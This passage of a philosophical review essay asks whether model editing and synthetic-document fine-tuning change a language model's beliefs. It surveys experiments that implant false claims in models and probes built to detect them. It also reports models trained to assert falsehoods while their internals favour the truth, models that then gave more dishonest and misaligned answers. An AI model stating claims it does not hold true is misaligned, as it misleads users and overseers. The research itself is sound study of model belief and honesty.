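So the model could improve its accuracy without learning anything about the tower. Joyce proved that whenever credences break the rules of probability, some set that obeys the rules is more accurate however the world turns out. Credences that already obey the rules can't be improved on in this way. Anything that aims at accurate credences should therefore have coherent ones.

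The argument does not show that every coherent set of credences is better than every incoherent one. A very successful edit might implant a falsehood coherently, with a credence of 0.99 in the false location and 0.01 in the true one. Since the tower is in Seattle, these credences have a Brier score of about 1.96, far worse than the muddled model's 0.865.

The argument also doesn't apply to systems that don't aim at truth, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that for this reason it doesn't apply to purely pre-trained models. Such a model learns from text that contains many contradictions, whereas people learn from a world without any. If the text is inconsistent enough, a model that has learned it well might, without error, give both a claim and its negation a credence above 0.5.

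Fine-tuned models are subject to both demands, which makes their mistakes hard to interpret. A contradiction might be a failure of rationality, or it might accurately reflect the pre-training text. To tell which, researchers would need a model pre-trained on text whose degree of consistency they know. Checking a large body of ordinary text for contradictions is practically impossible, so Hase, Hofweber and their colleagues built partly artificial text for their experiment.

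### An edit happens to the model

Coherence concerns beliefs held at one time, whereas the Bayesian norm for changing beliefs over time requires evidence. People get evidence by observing the world or hearing from others, but Hofweber and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as a language model's evidence. They conclude that this norm didn't yet apply to the models of 2024.

Hofweber and colleagues nevertheless say that editing and fine-tuning can change a model's beliefs. They call such a change "an external modification of the model". It is more like a change caused by a blow to the head than one caused by reading that the Space Needle has moved. The model doesn't make the change for a reason, so there is no point in asking whether it was rational to do so.

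If the model still aims at truth after the edit, its beliefs should be coherent, however it acquired them. It is irrational if it now believes the tower is in both Seattle and London, or if it still places the tower in the United States while placing London in England. The switch from Seattle to London isn't itself irrational, even though the model had no evidence for it. A single-fact edit changes the one answer without adjusting the model's other beliefs to fit.

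Some philosophers think a model's failure to respond to evidence is more serious. *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* argues that thinkers are rational by nature and that ChatGPT, if it thinks, doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. The paper concludes that ChatGPT doesn't think. If that is right, ChatGPT has no thoughts for an edit to revise. Hofweber and colleagues can resist this conclusion because they treat the norms separately. On their view, a system could have beliefs that ought to be consistent even if the norm about evidence doesn't apply to it.

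### Four doubts about editable beliefs

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues are more hesitant in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, where they give four reasons to doubt that models have beliefs an editor could change.

A model that learns from millions of authors may be better at simulating speakers than at being a speaker itself. To predict a text, it infers what sort of person wrote it and what that person would say. On this view, which Hase and colleagues take from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, the only beliefs involved are those of the people the model imitates. "The Space Needle is in London" names no speaker, so it is unclear whose beliefs the edit changes. The edit might change what the model predicts a careless travel writer would say, but not what it predicts an architect would say. Fine-tuning for truthful answers may give the model a perspective of its own, though nobody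 knows to what extent it has.

When an edit fails to spread to related questions, the editing method may be at fault, or the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent. The model may also still be modelling its training text and have no single set of beliefs to keep consistent.

Alternatively, a model may be more like a database, which has no aims of its own. If a database's contents conflict, the people who maintain it are responsible. Correcting the fares and directions after the Space Needle edit would then be the developers' job, and leaving them wrong would not be a fault in the model. Hase and colleagues again point to fine-tuning as a reason to expect more from a model than from a database, but they don't know how much more.

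Even a model with beliefs aimed at truth may never have learned to revise them, because its pre-training text and human ratings are fixed and don't require it to take in news about a changing world. Some setting of the weights should correspond to believing in the London tower and adjusting all other beliefs to match, but a few steps of training on one sentence may not find it. Hase and colleagues mention one piece of contrary evidence, which is that during fine-tuning, models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative than from unreliable ones.

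*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested purely pre-trained models from five families and found that larger and more capable models updated their credences more consistently with Bayes' theorem when given evidence in the prompt. Hofweber and colleagues hold that purely pre-trained models have no beliefs and are under no norm to update this way. They could reply that following a pattern differs from being subject to a norm. Still, the result suggests that models can learn something like revision from text prediction, perhaps because documents often present evidence before drawing a conclusion from it.

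But the ability is uneven. *AGM-Bench*, named after a classical theory of belief revision, gave seven models 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. The models nearly always accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they also changed beliefs it didn't affect, and after several revisions in a row they kept claims they should have withdrawn. The reasoning models, which included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, handled single revisions better but got worse faster over a series. Training may help. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports a finding by Qiu and colleagues that models apply Bayes' rule badly but do much better after training on a Bayesian model's predictions. None of this shows that editing a model's weights engages whatever ability it has, since an edit doesn't present the claim as evidence.

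The last doubt concerns confidence. A model can express 80% confidence that the answer is London by giving the word "London" a probability of 80%, or by writing "London, I am 80% sure of it" with certainty. If an editor wants to raise that confidence to 95%, raising the probability of the word "London" may not change the confidence stated in the model's answer. If the editor instead makes the model certain to write a hedged sentence, the word "London" also becomes certain, so anyone looking only at that word's probability will think the model overconfident.

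Nobody knows whether token probabilities or verbal hedges reflect a model's credences, so choosing one and ignoring the other won't solve this. Fine-tuning encourages models to put their uncertainty into words, or not to express it at all, and on some tests it makes token probabilities a worse guide to accuracy. The credence formula uses token probabilities and sets verbal hedges aside, so it may be least reliable for fine-tuned models, which are the main ones that Hofweber and colleagues think have beliefs.

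The evidence is mixed on whether the probabilities that models state reflect their beliefs. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities were good measures of belief in highly capable models, but *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni in which models' reported credences broke basic rules of probability.

### Can a state trained to be false aim at truth?

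Almost all tests of editing methods turn a true answer into a false one, as Hase and colleagues complain, and so does the Space Needle edit. This is a puzzle for the view that beliefs are supposed to be true. Hofweber and colleagues don't resolve it, but one can infer two answers from what they say.

One could hold that each state gets its function from whatever training selected it for. The edit selected the London state for producing "London", regardless of its truth, so the state would be more like imagining that one is a head chef than like believing it. On this reading, synthetic document fine-tuning seems even less likely to produce beliefs, because developers write the documents to convey a falsehood. Such text presumably can't give a model's states the function of being true, even if text chosen for its truth can.

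Or one could hold that the function belongs to the model as a whole. A model fine-tuned for truthfulness has many states that are supposed to be true, and the edit has added a false one. That state is a defective belief, like any other false belief. Similarly, someone who falls for a lie has a false belief, even though the liar wanted it to be false. An edit bypasses the model's judgement in a way that a lie doesn't bypass a person's, but if a surgeon could implant a conviction about the Space Needle, most of us would probably still call it a belief.

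The second answer fits their text better. They say coherence norms apply after an edit "as long as the model continues to aim at truthfulness", which makes the aim a property of the model. One false edit would leave that aim in place, but extensive training on falsehoods might gradually destroy it, and they don't say at what point the model would stop having beliefs.

Experiments can't yet show which of the two answers is right. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes an implanted claim from one that is role-playing the belief. It suggests implanting claims that the model would consider harmful, which would be a slight improvement because the model might refuse to role-play believing them.

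## Do edited models meet these standards?

Most of these standards require an edited model to change some of its other answers to fit the new claim. Researchers often can't test for this because nobody knows which answers should change.

### What should follow from an edit?

Hase and colleagues show that researchers may have no right answers to test an edited model against. In their example, an editor teaches a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The two might both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else, so it isn't clear what probability the model should give to "American" when someone asks for Obama's nationality. The philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for the possible world most similar to ours, but here it is hard to tell which world that is. Edits that only deny a fact often raise the same difficulty. For example, an edit saying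 that the British prime minister doesn't live at 10 Downing Street leaves open many other addresses.

The right consequences of an edit also depend on what the model believed beforehand. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox, in which a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black because it is a non-black thing that turned out not to be a raven. If every raven so far was black and the apple was the last unseen object in the world, it proves the claim, but it barely supports it if billions of objects remain unseen. Two rational people who disagree about the number of objects will therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple. Similarly, an odd answer from an edited model may be a failure of revision, or it may follow sensibly from another belief that the researchers never checked.

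Asking experts doesn't solve the problem, because they may reasonably disagree. For example, if a model is edited to classify a newly discovered species as a vertebrate, experts may differ on how likely the model should think it is that the species is venomous. Averaging the estimates of two opposed camps gives a probability that nobody holds.

### A small world with known answers

Hase and colleagues avoided these problems by training a language model only on simple sentences about an invented world. They generated the sentences, 204 million tokens in total, from the public database Wikidata and mixed in some errors. In this world, one property made another more likely. For example, where someone studied affected what job they probably had. The model had 83 million parameters (weights) and memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

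They compared this model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, a program that counted the same sentences and calculated exact probabilities. To find a person's likely job, it considered every school the person might have attended:

P(job) = Σ P(job | school) × P(school)

An edit to the school changes P(school), which changes P(job) by a known amount. The reasoner treated each edit as strong evidence, equivalent to either 1,000 new sentences or just enough new sentences to reach 95% confidence. The language model was edited with low-rank fine-tuning, which allows only a very simple change to each chosen block of weights.

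In one of the 5,000 test cases, the model was edited to answer that Grace Stone Coates had attended San Salvador University. In the world of the test cases, that makes Coates more likely to be a politician than a Hollywood producer, but the edited model's answers didn't reflect this. Across all the cases, accuracy on the edited prompt rose to 100%. Where the edit should also have changed a related answer, accuracy on that answer fell from 97% to 1%, presumably because the model kept giving the old one. Answers about other people and things hardly changed.

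Hase and colleagues also measured how far the model's probabilities departed from the rules of logic and probability, with an error of 0 meaning perfect coherence.

| What should agree | Error before editing | Error after editing |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and the statement that it is true or false | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| A claim and its negation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Two claims and their combination with "and" | 0.34 | 0.34 |
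| Two claims and their combination with "or" | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Most of this incoherence predated the editing. The model had memorised sentences containing "not", "and" and "or" without learning what the words mean, so testing it can't show whether editing makes coherent beliefs incoherent. The 1% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have memorised each person's job separately and never learned that schools affect jobs, in which case it had no inference to draw. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Because this one was only pre-trained, on text with deliberate errors, Hofweber and his colleagues would presumably say it had no beliefs to edit.

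Larger models start out more coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' probabilities are rarely exactly coherent but usually need only modest adjustment to become so.

### Does an edit survive the word "not"?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine methods for editing single facts on two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. All nine methods find where in the network a small change most affects the answer, and change the weights there. One edit replaced "French" with "English" as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. Liu and colleagues then asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

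On one standard set of edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to 96–98% of ordinary prompts and 67–77% of negated ones. When the researchers trained the edit on the negated sentence ("is *not* English") and then asked what the language *is*, the model still answered "English" 76–86% of the time. They conclude that the edits link a name to a word, largely regardless of the words between them.

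They describe the failure as total on all four datasets, but on one of them Llama-3 gave the edited answer to only 4–8% of negated prompts. The test is also a little ambiguous. "Not English" is true of the real Darrieux, so a model that still believed the original fact could complete the sentence that way without any shortcut, though this would hardly show that the edit had changed its belief.

Their other test is harder to explain away. They asked the model whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false. After edits with a popular method called MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93% of direct prompts but called only 37% of the corresponding statements true. Most other combinations of method and dataset also showed a large drop, though a few showed none.

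The old fact may survive such an edit. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a small set of weights on which many different edits depend. They then tested edits they had not used to find those weights. Setting 5–15% of the weights in an edited layer to zero made the original answer more probable than the new one again in 68–82% of cases. They conclude that MEMIT and the related method ROME suppress the original fact by sending later layers an exaggerated signal. This fits the shortcut explanation, but they did not check whether the edits had ever changed the model's related answers.

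Newer methods can extend an edit to more of the facts that follow from it. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes a method that stores updates in a separate memory, which the model can use at each step of its reasoning. In tests on 3,000 cases, its advantage over other methods held for chains of up to four facts. So the failures of MEMIT and similar methods don't show that every method of changing individual facts must fail.

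Written reasoning can also undo an edit. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models that answered correctly when they replied immediately. When they reasoned first, they recalled the new fact but called it "fictional" and went back to the old one. The paper attributes this to implausible edits, such as making Swedish the official language of Japan.

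### How deep do implanted claims go?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison of editing methods in *Believe It or Not*. They define belief depth as how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pre-training, and they tested 24 false claims in four classes. The classes were events after the model's training data ended (Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS), earlier events (a golfer turned down a rival tour), subtle technical errors (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane) and egregious technical errors (gravity follows an inverse-cube law).

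For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. This partly addresses the problem of consequences, because the description can include details such as whether a year is still the same length under the new law of gravity. They then implanted the claim in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: using the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts, breaking the description into single-sentence edits for AlphaEdit, a recent method, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

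The tests of generality were tasks in which the claim mattered but went unmentioned. A model given the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, except on egregious claims in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting only part of the story.

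With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. This fits the idea that varied text discourages shortcuts. Most claims needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to take hold. However, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that synthetic documents about topics such as factory farming changed a model's attitude on closely related questions but not its behaviour in later tasks.

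Slocum and colleagues tested robustness by telling the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, asking them to find errors in a text that supported the claim, and having another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it, though they gave up egregious claims more easily. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference for Qwen3-32B, which they also tested. In one case it noted that 350°F was the common advice and still settled on 450°F.

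The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Ordinary training may produce similar inconsistencies. A discussion of *Negation Neglect* describes rough early experiments in which some models repeated the conclusions of retracted papers, although they identified the papers as retracted when asked directly.

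Robustness is a questionable test of belief. A model told "You were just finetuned on something false" has received true, relevant evidence, and a rational believer would become less confident. People also abandon beliefs when they hear good arguments, and we don't conclude that they never held them. Neither Herrmann and Levinstein nor Hofweber and colleagues require beliefs to resist challenge. The prompted models' collapse does show that their new answers depended on one removable instruction, which makes role-play a good explanation.

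Synthetic documents work best when the unedited model already gives the false claim a high probability, which leaves less to revise. The probability that it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation in results on most measures. The model already leaned towards many of the false claims about recent events, because the true events were surprising and weren't in its training data.

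### Do implanted claims look true inside the model?

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. In models that had been prompted or trained on documents, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. Since the probe was trained only on other subjects, this is good evidence that the models represent the implanted claims in the same format as ordinary knowledge. But the probe gave much the same result for prompted models as for trained ones, so it can't by itself distinguish a lasting belief from a temporary instruction.

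They also trained an adversarial probe specifically to catch implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and added 20 subjects that they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. It caught most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

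The difference a probe detects may not be disbelief. Synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and a probe could pick up traces of this. Including true implanted claims guards against a probe that only detects synthetic text, but not against every such clue. When Slocum and colleagues examined what one adversarial probe used, they found patterns linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how "normal" a statement seemed. The link to hypotheticals is more worrying, because it is possible to entertain a hypothesis without believing it.

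In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated a model's intermediate activations into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up while the model discussed a claim. These words were prominent when the original model discussed a false claim, but not when a model trained on synthetic documents discussed the false claim implanted by that training. The training also made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones.

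The result also depends on how the training text presents the claim. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of a 27-billion-parameter model on false outcomes of 12 news events. They trained some on text generated by a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false, and others on text describing a coherent world in which that outcome was true. The models trained on the first kind of text all asserted the false outcome, but a probe often still favoured the true one. After training on the second kind, the probe usually favoured the false outcome.

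### How the edits compare with the four requirements

Slocum and colleagues conclude that synthetic documents often implant claims that behave like genuine knowledge, while Liu and colleagues conclude that single-fact editing relies on shortcuts. Neither team went through Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements one by one, so the judgements below go beyond what either team claims.

Accuracy concerns the model's whole representation of truth, and it largely survives training on synthetic documents. The probes that Slocum and colleagues trained on edited models worked on other sets of simple statements. A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, reports some damage in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, where the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on mathematics problems reduced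 it to 0.75, so unfamiliar text may be partly responsible. For single-fact edits, the main evidence is that answers on other subjects stay correct, which doesn't test the internal representation.

Single-fact edits do worst on coherence. A model that answers "English" and then denies that the language is English fails the simplest check, although that check again tests outputs. Training on synthetic documents has had only small tests of coherence. The forum post gives average probe scores for claims that should become more likely after the training, and for their negations. The two averages should add up to 1. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the sums for three false claims were 0.87, 0.97 and 0.98 before training and 0.80, 0.88 and 0.88 afterwards. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the sums moved closer to 1 for two claims and further away for the third. This is weak evidence, because each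 set had 20 statements and all three claims were wildly false, but it suggests that the implanted claims were not fully coherent with related claims. None of these studies tested internal representations of implanted claims joined by "and" or "or".

Models trained on synthetic documents meet the uniformity requirement fairly well for plausible claims, because a probe trained on general knowledge classifies those claims as true. The adversarial probe's result is compatible with this, because one decoding method can work across subjects even if another finds a difference. Slocum and colleagues report no comparable success for AlphaEdit.

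The evidence that edited models meet the use requirement is suggestive. Something the model learns from synthetic documents affects its code, estimates and arguments. But none of these experiments pushed the representation of an implanted claim back towards falsity and checked whether the oven code and the maintenance budget changed too. The instructed models in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' study seem to fail the requirement, because a representation that favours the true outcome isn't producing answers that state the false one.

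### Hofweber's conditions

Most of these experiments used models that developers had fine-tuned to give helpful and truthful answers, so these models plausibly had beliefs on Hofweber and colleagues' account before the edit. None of the teams set out to test whether the models still aimed at truth afterwards. *Knowingly Wrong* gives some reason to worry that they may not have. The more its models still favoured the true fact while asserting the false one, the more often they gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In a related experiment on false answers to mathematics problems, the models also shifted towards dishonesty. Training may therefore damage a model's aim at truth most when it fails to change what the model believes.

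None of the studies calculated a credence from all the ways a model might agree or disagree. The true-or-false test by Liu and colleagues comes closest, and it suggests that many single-fact edits would leave the model's credence in the new claim below 0.5. Models with single-fact edits clearly fail Hofweber and colleagues' standard of coherence, and models edited with synthetic documents probably fall partly short of it. On their view, this makes the models irrational but doesn't show that they lack the belief, and neither kind of edit is at fault for being made without evidence.

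### Reading the same results through behaviour

A dispositionalist would probably say that a typical single-fact edit changes too few dispositions to count as a change of belief. The model edited with the 450°F baking claim has many of the right dispositions, so it seems to believe the claim, and the inverse-cube model is a borderline case. An interpretationist would choose the description that best predicts what the model does. "It ties this name to this word" predicts that a model will answer "English" even after "is not", while "it believes her mother tongue is English" doesn't. For the baking model, the better description is that it believes the claim, because that single assumption predicts its oven code, its budget and its arguments in the debate.

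These readings can conflict with probe results. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to take on historical characters and tested it on false claims those people would have accepted, such as that an ether carries light. After simple fine-tuning on in-character dialogue, the model defended such claims 14% of the time when challenged. After more thorough character training, it defended them 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time, yet the claims' average probe score had moved only about an eighth of the way from false to true. A dispositionalist could say that this model had come to believe in the ether, or nearly so, while someone who requires an internal representation of the claim as true would say that it was still mostly playing a part.
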